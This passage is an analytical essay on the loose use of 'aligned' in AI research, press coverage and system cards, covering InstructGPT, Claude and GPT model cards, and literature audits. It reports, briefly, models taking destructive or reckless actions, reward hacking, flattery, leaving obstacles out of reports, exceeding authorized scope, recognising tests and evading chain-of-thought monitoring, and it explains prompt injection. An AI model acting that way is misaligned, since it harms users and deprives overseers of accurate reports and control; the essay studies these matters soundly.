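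VentureBeat has the clearest case of a preference result being reported as an alignment result. In the paper, labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3. VentureBeat writes that models a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 "generate better-aligned text". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the reporter some encouragement by saying in the same article that simple techniques could "greatly increase the alignment of GPT-3". He added that the "safer, more aligned models" were doing much better in the market, and Leike said that about half of the traffic on OpenAI's paid service already went through InstructGPT. Customers' choices are good evidence that a product is useful, but they don't show that it is harmless.

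The same VentureBeat article cautions that InstructGPT is no less biased than GPT-3, can be confused by false premises and is in theory easier to misuse, since it follows intentions better. It also objects that the researchers "didn't investigate" how labelers might have introduced bias. That objection is partly unfair, because OpenAI ran a test with a second group of labelers, but the article is right that people from different backgrounds can disagree about what counts as toxic.

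MIT Technology Review has the narrowest definition. In its opening, it defines "alignment" as jargon for following users' instructions and presents cleaner language, greater accuracy and fewer errors as the result. This definition fits the InstructGPT paper's best evidence, but following instructions better does not imply the other improvements. The magazine says the model improves in these ways "unless explicitly told not to do so", yet on the toxicity test InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 only when told to be respectful.

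Tech Brew didn't use the word "aligned" and didn't need it to explain the results. It reported that the models follow instructions better, are less likely to produce misinformation and are at least slightly less likely to be toxic, but still show bias.

### OpenAI's second thoughts in August

Seven months after the announcement, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the company's plans in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They write that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow both explicit intent and implicit intent, such as truthfulness, fairness and safety. But they call the current versions "quite far from fully aligned", because the models sometimes fail to follow simple instructions, aren't always truthful, don't reliably refuse harmful tasks, and can be biased or toxic. Some customers also found the models noticeably less creative than the base models, a difference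 that public benchmarks had not revealed.

OpenAI also doesn't expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, though it considers the method a core building block. RLHF depends on people judging a system's work accurately, and OpenAI warns that more capable models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth, like the approval-seeker in the earlier example. To address this, OpenAI proposes training models to help people evaluate other models. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when they had model-written critiques.

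The team goes further in its list of limitations, acknowledging that the hardest parts of alignment may be unrelated to building a good training signal. In the terms used earlier, solving reward specification might leave goal internalization unsolved. The January announcement does not mention this possibility.

| Text | Claim about alignment | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, title | None, only "to follow instructions" | None |
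| Paper, abstract | Ouyang and colleagues: a "promising direction" for aligning models with human intent | "Simple mistakes" |
| Paper, limitations | None | "Neither fully aligned nor fully safe" |
| January post | OpenAI: "more aligned" models | "Far from fully aligned or fully safe" |
| Fortune | Kahn: "significant progress" on "The Alignment Problem" | Problem not completely solved |
| Axios | Axios: "aligned" AI aims to be more honest and less toxic or biased | "Far from fully aligned", and no less biased |
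| VentureBeat | VentureBeat: "better-aligned text" | No less biased, easier to misuse |
| MIT Technology Review, opening | MIT Technology Review: "alignment" is following instructions | Depends on what the user asks for |
| August post | OpenAI: trained to follow explicit and implicit intent | "Quite far from fully aligned" |

Every outlet kept some of the caveats, and Axios and VentureBeat both reported the bias result that OpenAI had left out of its abstract and its post. Readers were more likely to be misled by the definition of "alignment" than by missing caveats, because the word meant following instructions in one report, a set of virtues in another and the control of future AGI in a third.

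The word "fully" in "far from fully aligned" adds to the confusion. It seems to place a model on a scale from unaligned to aligned, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters said what the scale measures.

### "Best-aligned" models

Since 2025, laboratories have mostly made comparative claims. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as its most aligned frontier model so far. Kutasov and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score on one misconduct test was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, but the finding doesn't refute the launch claim, since Opus 4.5 came out afterwards.

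Anthropic made a stronger claim in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not make generally available. *Section 4a*, part of an independent online guide to the card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned release "by a significant margin". The main evidence, according to the guide, was pilot use, a check for reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) during training, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and tests by outside groups. There were also case studies of destructive actions, honesty and how well the model followed the constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave.

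*Overview*, from the same guide, gives some of the figures. The model took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25% for a model two generations earlier. Its resistance to misuse more than doubled, and the success rate of prompt injection fell from about 20% to near zero. (In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.)

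These tests are much closer to the stronger meanings of "aligned" than the win rates of 2022 were. Several set a standard that every model compared could fail, and they cover what a model does with tools as well as how much people like its replies. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the most thorough outside readers of system cards, agreed that the model looked highly aligned for practical purposes, "by the standards of LLMs". He noted that it still took overeager or mistaken actions, but reportedly less often than earlier models.

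Anthropic also wrote in the card that it believes the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals. This is close to Christiano's sense of "aligned", and it requires the kind of inference from behaviour discussed in the previous section.

One incident from the card shows why the two senses need separate evidence. A researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job that was no longer useful. The model stopped it in a way that also took down every similar job, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. This was a failure of alignment by Leike's behavioural definition. Whether it was one by Christiano's depends on what the model was trying to do, and it may well have been trying to help. Anthropic calls such conduct "reckless", but says it generally doesn't mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

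### How a better-aligned model can be riskier

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The two statements are compatible because "aligned" here describes how the model tends to behave, while risk also depends on what it can do and what people let it do. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs.

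In its separate risk report on the model, Anthropic gives three reasons for concern: the model can still take worrying actions to get around obstacles, is much more capable, and is used more autonomously. Its skill at programming and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions.

A simple formula shows how these effects can outweigh better behaviour:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful actions × average harm per action

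The fall in destructive actions from 25% to 0.8% is a reduction by a factor of about 31. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people give the new model ten times as many tasks in which such an action is possible, and that each action does five times as much damage because the model has access to more important systems. Expected harm then changes by a factor of 10 × 5 × (0.8/25), or 1.6. The model would be far better behaved on each task, yet total harm would rise by 60%. (The real rates in ordinary use are probably quite different, since Anthropic's figures come from tests.)

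The comparison also doesn't show whether 0.8% is good enough. That rate may be tolerable for a coding assistant whose user can undo its changes, but not for an agent with control over a hospital's records. Deciding whether a model is "aligned enough for this use" requires a threshold, and a series of models can each be "more aligned than the last model" without any of them reaching it.

Even the ranking of models can be unclear when there are many measures. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model improved over Opus 4.7 on "most alignment measures" and had a profile similar to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic still called its best-aligned model. Opus 4.8 was much less likely to leave flawed code unreported, and it took fewer reckless actions. Two models with similar profiles could change places in the ranking if someone gave more weight to honesty and less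 to over-refusal.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports more mixed results. Compared with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, the model gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often.

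The security results look like an improvement in both respects if the standard is doing what the user wants, but the drop in refusals is a step backwards if the standard is harmlessness. Anyone making a single ranking of "aligned" models would have to decide whose intentions count, which is the question the shoplifting prompt raised for InstructGPT.

Anthropic's overall judgement in the September card is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low. This is an absolute claim rather than a ranking, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, but it also leaves more to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his November 2026 review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that this risk was still low. But he complained that Anthropic arrives at its risk categories by collecting a great deal of data and then going by feel.

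### OpenAI's shelved model and its successor

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o after release, but in September 2026 it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This standard is absolute, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed it even if it had behaved better on average than its predecessor.

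By late November, OpenAI had published a system card for two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so its similar alignment scores came with greater capability.

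OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time.

His argument depends on how models behave when they recognize a test. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it does. Let m be its rate of misconduct when it doesn't recognize a test, and e the share of tests it recognizes. The measured rate is then

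measured misconduct = (1 − e) × m

An older model with m = 2% that recognizes 20% of tests would have a measured rate of 1.6%, while a newer one with m = 2.5% that recognizes 60% would have a measured rate of 1.0%. The newer model would look better aligned although it behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. OpenAI's results don't show that this happened, and a model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour. But as evaluation awareness rises, a laboratory needs more evidence before it can conclude that a better score reflects better behaviour. Anthropic had also reported some concerning hints of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8.

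*How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. The section on fixed tests covers evaluation awareness and "external validity" (whether results carry over to real use). OpenAI accepts that each method has gaps, and writes that it can't claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it.

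This improves considerably on the January 2022 announcement, which had no separate measure for "more aligned". OpenAI's marketing has changed less. Its news page lists a November 2026 product announcement titled "GPT-6 Cyber: Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". Here "aligned" could mean that the agent obeys its authorized user, refuses attackers or stays inside its assigned network, and the title doesn't specify which.

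AI companies also write their own system cards. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after leading the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Robinson believes that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He is criticizing their culture, and his criticism doesn't show that any particular result was false. Many of the findings above are unfavorable to the companies that published them, which makes the findings somewhat more credible. But the company still chooses which tests to run and whether the summary begins with a ranking or a risk.

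### Did "value-aligned" sell Claude to the European Parliament?

A buyer may treat a developer's public claim of alignment as an assurance. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, give the example of the European Parliament, which uses Claude to answer questions about its historical archives. They write that the Parliament's choice "was based on Anthropic's claim that its Constitutional AI is value-aligned". They add that such a claim has been enough for governments to accept these models as legally compliant.

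Smart and colleagues' source is *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. They attribute it to Kris Shrishak, who is also one of their co-authors. ICCL obtained internal documents from the Parliament through an access request, so its account is better evidence than a press release.

The documents support part of the claim, since officials do seem to have accepted a description of Claude's training instead of doing their own checks. The Parliament's Archive Unit wrote that the model follows an "AI Constitutional approach", which "ensures" that its answers respect the values in the United Nations' declaration of human rights. The unit also relied on this approach to prevent the improper processing of personal data. ICCL argues that the Parliament should instead have checked the system against European data protection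 law and the AI Act, and reports that the Parliament carried out no risk assessment or data protection impact assessment.

But the ICCL report does not show that this was why the Parliament chose Claude. The Archive Unit compared Claude with Amazon's model Titan on thirty questions in French. It said it had also tried a version of ChatGPT but provided no documents about that test. ICCL describes the Parliament as locked into Amazon's cloud, where both models were available. The Parliament got access to Claude through an existing contract between the European Commission and Amazon. Convenience and the test answers could explain the choice at least as well as any claim about values.

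The parties' public statements don't settle the matter either. Davies (2024), in *An AI tool is making the European Parliament’s history easier to understand*, quotes Ludovic Delepine, the head of the archives unit, on the need to search a huge set of documents, keep control of the system and prevent others from collecting its data. He doesn't mention values or alignment. Anthropic's customer page, *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, lists Constitutional AI as a key feature of the tool, "ensuring trustworthy and controlled use". So the company promoted the method to buyers, though the page doesn't use the word "aligned".

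It would be more accurate to say that the Parliament's archivists cited Constitutional AI as an assurance about human rights and privacy. Smart and colleagues also base their broader statement about "governments" on this one case, which concerns a parliament's archive unit.

The officials' word "ensures" is a bigger overstatement than anything in the InstructGPT coverage, because Constitutional AI can make harmful replies less likely but can't rule them out. It also has little to do with accuracy, which is what people mostly need from an archive. ICCL reports that in the Parliament's own test, Claude gave the first president of the European Commission as "Robert Schuman 7", which is probably the address of a café in Brussels.

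## Audits of the literature and proposed rules for using the word

A handful of well-known papers can't show how common loose usage is. Smart and colleagues, who raised the case of the European Parliament, also read a larger sample. They started from four heavily cited papers: InstructGPT, Anthropic's two helpful-and-harmless papers, and a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and others that trained simple agents on people's choices. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ranked them by citations, and dropped those that mention "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered questions about how it treats human values.

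The table gives some of the results, with the share of cases in which two annotators of the same paper gave the same answer.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe "values" | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
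| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

The last column, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each answered "no definition" for a random 80% of papers, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 75.1% is only slightly better, and gives a κ of 0.22. The κ is low partly because the answers are so lopsided, so it doesn't make the finding worthless. But Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, while the 15 figures in their table average 70%.

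Their charts pool all annotators' answers. If the 79% does too, and annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, then both annotators found no definition in only about two-thirds of the papers, which is still a clear majority. The figure for unchanging values is much less reliable, since annotators disagreed on that question about half the time.

Smart and colleagues' figures on raters are inconsistent. They report that 29 of the 94 papers state how many people rated outputs, and that 77% of the papers with human raters don't. If those 29 papers are the remaining 23%, then about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. Perhaps one figure is based on annotators' answers and the other on papers. The papers that gave a number usually reported fewer than 100 raters.

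The choice of starting papers also affects the results. All four are about learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences as data. An audit that began with legal or philosophical work on AI would probably have found fewer papers that let preferences stand in for values. Smart and colleagues also classify 87% of the papers as using utility maximization, but they call this unsurprising because RLHF maximizes a reward by design.

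A bigger limitation is that the audit concerns "values", not "aligned". A paper can define "aligned" precisely without mentioning values, or deliberately decline to discuss them. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that they did not need to solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. The InstructGPT paper likewise says that it does not align its model to human values in general. Counting missing definitions treats such decisions as oversights. Measuring how often papers overclaim would require comparing each paper's claims with what it tested.

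### What developers disclose

The companies that train the most widely used models often describe them in technical reports or system cards instead of academic papers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined such documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions, including what objectives the developers chose, who chose them, who rated the outputs and what happened when objectives conflicted. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science).

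All six families aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. For half of them, Chalkidis found no statement about who chose these objectives, and he infers that the development teams chose them on their companies' behalf. Most developers don't claim that their objectives represent human values, though he names Anthropic and Alibaba as exceptions.

Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama releases came with detailed information, and later releases in all three families came with less or none. OpenAI described how it screened InstructGPT's labelers, who they were and what instructions they followed. Chalkidis found nothing comparable for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic mentions several "data work platforms" in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 but doesn't say how many people rated outputs or what they were like. Google doesn't say in its Gemini reports how much preference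 data it collected.

Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy as an explanation, but he thinks other causes matter more. Developers shifted their attention to reasoning and tool use, they may have had little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly trained on text and judgments from other models. System cards also devoted more space to test results, so readers of a recent one can learn a lot about how a model behaves but very little about whose judgments shaped it.

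He assigned all the grades in his survey himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would agree. His list of main documents for GPT also leaves out OpenAI's Model Spec, which specifies whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

He also misreads one detail of the best-documented case when he finds it unclear how OpenAI collected preference data from its customers without training them. The customers only wrote prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. Readers of a press release about "human feedback" have little chance of understanding this if a specialist can miss it in a paper that discloses so much.

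### Saying which behaviour counts

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, offer a vocabulary for saying more specifically what "alignment" means. The title comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used "empty signifier" for a term that rallies people because each group can give it its own meaning. They argue that almost nobody objects to "alignment" as an aim because it commits nobody to anything in particular. But anyone who collects training data has to choose a more specific meaning, because raters need a question to answer.

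They ask researchers to report two choices. The first is which behaviours count, either broadly (whatever makes an answer "better") or specifically (named qualities such as honesty). The second is who decides what those words mean. In a prescriptive project, the researchers write detailed definitions and treat disagreement among raters as error. In a descriptive one, the raters decide for themselves, and their disagreements may be of interest. Kirk and colleagues place existing datasets like this:

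| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, with guidelines on what makes one "good" | OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that searches the web, with detailed rules for comparing answers |
| Descriptive | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons |

The DPO paper uses "human preferences" to mean two different things, which its abstract does not distinguish. Rafailov and colleagues trained one model on OpenAI's summary comparisons and another on Anthropic's conversations, datasets in opposite corners of the grid. The phrase meant people's judgments under OpenAI's definition of a good summary in the first dataset, and whatever Anthropic's crowdworkers took "helpful" and "harmless" to mean in the second.

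Kirk and colleagues advocate only "knowing and reporting your coordinates" and don't say which corner of the grid is best. This makes the rule easy to accept but limits what it can do. A team could truthfully report that its raters interpreted "harmless" for themselves, and readers would still not know what the raters thought it meant. The grid also describes the training data rather than the trained model, and a dataset that rewards honesty, even carefully defined, doesn't guarantee an honest model.

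Researchers can't define every word. Kirk and colleagues quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" explains that everyone can see what a horse is. They accept that "length" needs less explanation than "harmlessness". So researchers applying the rule have to judge which words readers are likely to interpret differently, and "aligned" is clearly one of them.

### Naming the raters

Smart and colleagues criticise papers for not saying whose values they mean or how many people rated the outputs. Kirk and colleagues also want researchers to explain how the raters' identities affect the results. They warn that without this explanation, the views of a few American crowdworkers can pass for universal ones.

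A large number of comparisons does not make up for a small number of raters. If 60% of a population prefers one style of answer and a developer asks 40 people drawn at random, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Collecting 30,000 comparisons from those same 40 people would measure their preferences very precisely but barely improve the estimate for the whole population. With 13,000 people, the size of the largest pool that Smart and colleagues found, the margin would fall below one point.

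But neither calculation applies to a real pool unless the raters are a random sample, and they rarely are. OpenAI picked labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers, so a larger pool chosen in the same way would have had the same slant. A developer who reports only that it used many raters could make the data look more representative than it is.

Demographic summaries help somewhat. Anthropic's 2022 paper reported that its crowdworkers were all based in the United States and, as Chalkidis notes, that 68% were White and over 70% had a university degree. Kirk and colleagues, however, cite the same dataset as an example of one that makes no provision for annotators' identity. Both can be right, because a summary of the whole group doesn't show who made which choice, so nobody can use it to check whether older and younger raters disagreed about what was harmful. Attaching a profile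 to every choice would solve this, but would leave raters with somewhat less privacy.

Naming people is also not enough when a model does the rating. For Zephyr, the equivalent would be to name the version of GPT-4 that scored the answers and give the instructions it received.

### Opening the training process to scrutiny

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that developers disclose how they select and train raters, how they choose examples, what kind of feedback they collect and how they check its quality. They also propose that developers describe the reward model, including how its training deals with disagreement, and report evaluations of the finished system, the risks they expect and their plans for correcting failures.

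Such a list would have helped with several of the cases above. Readers of Wen and colleagues' experiment would have known from the start that the training software cut off most of each passage. OpenAI would have had to explain, in its account of the flattering GPT-4o, how much weight the thumbs-up signal had.

Companies can object that this would give competitors valuable methods and data, and that publishing the details of safety training would help people bypass it. Both objections have some force against publication, but less against confidential disclosure to an auditor. The auditor would still need the skill and independence to use the information, and the public would have to trust the auditor's findings.

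The list is also dated, because Casper and colleagues wrote it when post-training centred on human comparisons. A complete account of a 2026 model would also have to cover the models that produced its training data and the programs that checked its answers. Disclosure alone doesn't settle what to call the result, since a company could publish everything on the list and still put "aligned" in the title.

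### Choosing a narrower word

Another option is to use a different word for each meaning. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes splitting alignment into "aimability" and "goalcraft". Aimability means creating systems that do what their creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability, but people who hear the word "alignment" assume that somebody has also taken care of the goals.

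This split would have helped the Parliament's archivists. They wanted an assurance about human rights, which is a question of goalcraft, but relied on a description of a training method. But "aimability" leaves open whose intention should win when a creator, an owner and a user want different things. A win rate would also be weak evidence of aimability, for the same reason it is weak evidence of alignment.

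"Preference-tuned" is a more modest replacement because it describes how developers made a model without implying anything about whether the model is safe or well-meaning. Chen and colleagues already used it for the models whose rankings they tested, and it would suit most technical passages in papers about DPO.

The term "preference-tuned" doesn't cover everything that researchers now call alignment. LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any preference data, so "instruction-tuned" would be the right word for it. "Preference" also suggests that a person made the choices, which is misleading when a language model made them.

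"Preference-tuned" has a further disadvantage for researchers, because it describes only the training. If Ouyang and colleagues had used it for InstructGPT, they would still have needed other words for what the tuning achieved. They could have written "follows instructions more often" and "makes up facts less often in summaries", but no single adjective conveys both results.

### Keeping "alignment" for what an AI is trying to do

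Christiano's 2018 definition already reserves "aligned" for this. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022), he also asks people to separate the research problem from the products that use its methods. He worries that companies will use alignment techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who find such systems annoying might turn against alignment research as a whole.

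Stephen Casper, the disclosure proposals' lead author, agreed with this worry in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he disputed that preventing an AI catastrophe is separate work from improving current products. GPT-4o's flattery partly supports him, because it was an ordinary product failure that came from rewarding approval, the same failure OpenAI feared in more capable systems. Researchers who strictly separate the two kinds of work could overlook such cases.

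A different objection is that the line between alignment and capability is blurred. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is more capable and also does more of what they intend. The objection works against Leike's behavioural definition, which depends on what the system does. It works less well against Christiano's, since a weak chess program may be trying to win just as much as a strong one.

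Christiano's definition suggests that a language model becomes more capable when it learns to understand an instruction, and more aligned when it starts trying to carry out an instruction it already understood. Experimenters often can't tell which has happened, because the model gives better answers in both cases.

That difficulty is the rule's main drawback. In one online exchange, a defender of the word argued that InstructGPT was mostly trying to do what users wanted, to the extent that it was trying to do anything, and so should be called "more aligned" than GPT-3. A critic replied that the system might not have much of an intent at all, and that if it did, nobody knew what it was. Both accepted Christiano's definition for the sake of argument and still disagreed about the best-known example. Under this rule, an honest author in 2022 could not have confidently called any language model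 aligned or unaligned.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, suggests a compromise. It counts a model as misaligned if the user would prefer a different output and the model can both produce that output and tell that the user wants it. Like Christiano's definition, this one doesn't count a model as misaligned merely because it lacks an ability, but researchers can test whether a model meets it without knowing the model's motives.

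GPT-3 fits this description on some of the InstructGPT prompts. A few-shot prefix nearly doubled its share of wins, so it had an ability that the ordinary prompt didn't bring out. In this sense, it is reasonable to call InstructGPT "more aligned than GPT-3" on such prompts.

The test has two limitations, however. Researchers can show that a model is able to do something by finding a prompt that makes it do so, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model can't do it. The test also requires someone to know which output the user would prefer on reflection, and the rater in the contract example didn't know this.

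### A property of systems or of research?

Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but confusing labels for research. The effects of research are hard to predict, and RLHF itself made models both more obedient and better at completing tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about the dangers. Most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it fits neither label.

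This rule would affect many papers on preference optimization. A team with a new loss function could no longer call it a contribution to "alignment" just because it belongs to the DPO family. They would have to show that the resulting models were more aligned, and say in what sense.

Ngo doesn't expect people to give up the phrase "alignment research", so he also proposes a definition. He sorts research by whether it concerns average or worst-case behaviour, and by whether it is engineering, the study of behaviour or the study of what happens inside a model. He defines alignment research as work that is close to studying the inner workings of models with the worst case in mind. He puts RLHF under engineering, halfway between the average and the worst case. He concedes that such placements are subjective.

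A review published with the post agrees with the general direction but finds "average" unclear, since an average depends on which situations one includes. It also argues that alignment always involves two parties, an AI and a person or group, and that people are often confused about what they want. This is a good objection to calling alignment a property of AIs at all. Like "married", "aligned" is incomplete until somebody names the other party. Many of the abstracts discussed above refer only to "human preferences" or "human values", without specifying whose.

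A later post, *What just happened?*, goes further, arguing that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Its author, who worked at OpenAI from 2021, recalls colleagues describing WebGPT as an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. The author thinks a far-sighted team interested only in capabilities would have done nearly the same work as that in OpenAI's RLHF papers.

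Much of this is one insider's memory, and the same work could have had both motives. To show that RLHF mattered more than imitation, the author also cites the smallest InstructGPT model's win over the largest GPT-3 and wrongly says that this GPT-3 had been fine-tuned on demonstrations. It was ordinary GPT-3. The general point doesn't depend on this mistake. Readers can learn something from the label "alignment" about why people did a project, or how they justified it, but they can't infer that the resulting model is safe.

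### Who started calling models "aligned"?

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, have argued about where the current usage came from. One believed that it began with OpenAI and ChatGPT, and that most senior alignment researchers had been reluctant to apply the word to existing models. Others replied with earlier examples: the Codex paper used the word in a similar way in July 2021, OpenAI announced InstructGPT as "more aligned" in January 2022, and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless paper came out seven months before ChatGPT.

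The dates show that this use of the word didn't originate with ChatGPT. They don't settle whether companies or alignment researchers were responsible, because the researchers often worked at the companies. Leike and Christiano had both written influential definitions of alignment before they co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues had published a definition a month before OpenAI's announcement.

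"Aligned" never had an agreed technical definition, though some critics say that companies took a clear term and diluted it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used "value alignment" for matching an AI's objective to human values, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early research group in the field, applied "aligned" to systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano wrote about "AI control" until 2017. None of these meanings is the same as winning comparisons, so the critics are right that the usage became weaker.

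### The case for leaving the word alone

Sciences routinely give ordinary words local meanings, and a paper can defend a loose use of "aligned" on those grounds only if it states its meaning and sticks to it. The same condition applies to the papers on DPO. The audit by Smart and colleagues found that, at least for "values", the local definition is usually missing.

The other defence concerns the opposite error, understating what systems can do. In *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), Samuel Bowman warns that researchers who want to correct exaggerated claims about language technology can make this error, for example by citing the failures of an old or weak system as if they applied to the best current ones. This also misleads people and can leave them unprepared for the effects of systems that work better than they expect.

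Some criticism of alignment goes too far. Smart and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who argues that reliable alignment is impossible because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many "misaligned" functions. He concludes that a model is always far more likely to go wrong later than not. Good behaviour so far can't prove good behaviour in future, but the number of possible functions doesn't determine how likely each one is, since training heavily favours some of them. By the same reasoning, no thermometer could be trusted tomorrow, because infinitely many faulty thermometers would have given the same readings until today.

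InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, so saying that preference training only makes models sound pleasant would also be an underclaim. Someone told only that such models were "not really aligned" might not realise how useful they had become, or how much people would come to rely on them.

Bowman's warning is a good reason to report improvements accurately, but it doesn't justify describing them with a word as vague as "aligned". An optimist may read the word as "safe", and a sceptic may miss a real result because they dismiss the word as marketing.

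### Two sentences rewritten

The rewritten sentences below apply the proposals to the two best-known abstracts. They are illustrations and do not come from the papers or the critics.

In the InstructGPT abstract, Ouyang and colleagues present "an avenue for aligning language models with user intent" by fine-tuning them with human feedback. Under the rules above, the sentence could become:

> We fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors, who followed our instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when we gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to help it.

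The new version makes clear that contractors, not users, judged the answers. It also states who instructed them, where the prompts came from and which model was used for comparison. A reader could no longer take it as a claim about what the model is trying to do, or assume that it covers toxicity and bias.

In the DPO abstract, Rafailov and colleagues write that their method can fine-tune models "to align with human preferences as well as or better than existing methods". This could become:

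> DPO fits a language model directly to recorded choices between pairs of outputs. When we used it to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 57% for PPO.

The change is larger here because "human preferences" hid that GPT-4 was the main judge. The small gap between 61% and 57% also describes the result better than "as well as or better than" does. A longer version could add the volunteers' verdict.

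Both rewritten sentences are longer and duller than the originals, and their figures mean little to someone who doesn't know the models. They also leave out something the authors had good reason to say. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a general method, supported by a mathematical derivation and three experiments, and a sentence about Reddit summaries makes it sound like a trick for summarizing Reddit. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that work on current models could help with a problem they expected to get worse. Someone searching for research on that problem might never find the rewritten abstract.

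A separate sentence about the aim would recover most of this. Ouyang and colleagues could have added that they see the work as a step towards models that do what their users intend, and that they have not yet tested whether the method works where people can't judge the answers. Rafailov and colleagues could have written that they expect DPO to work for other kinds of preference data. Readers could then distinguish the results from the hopes.
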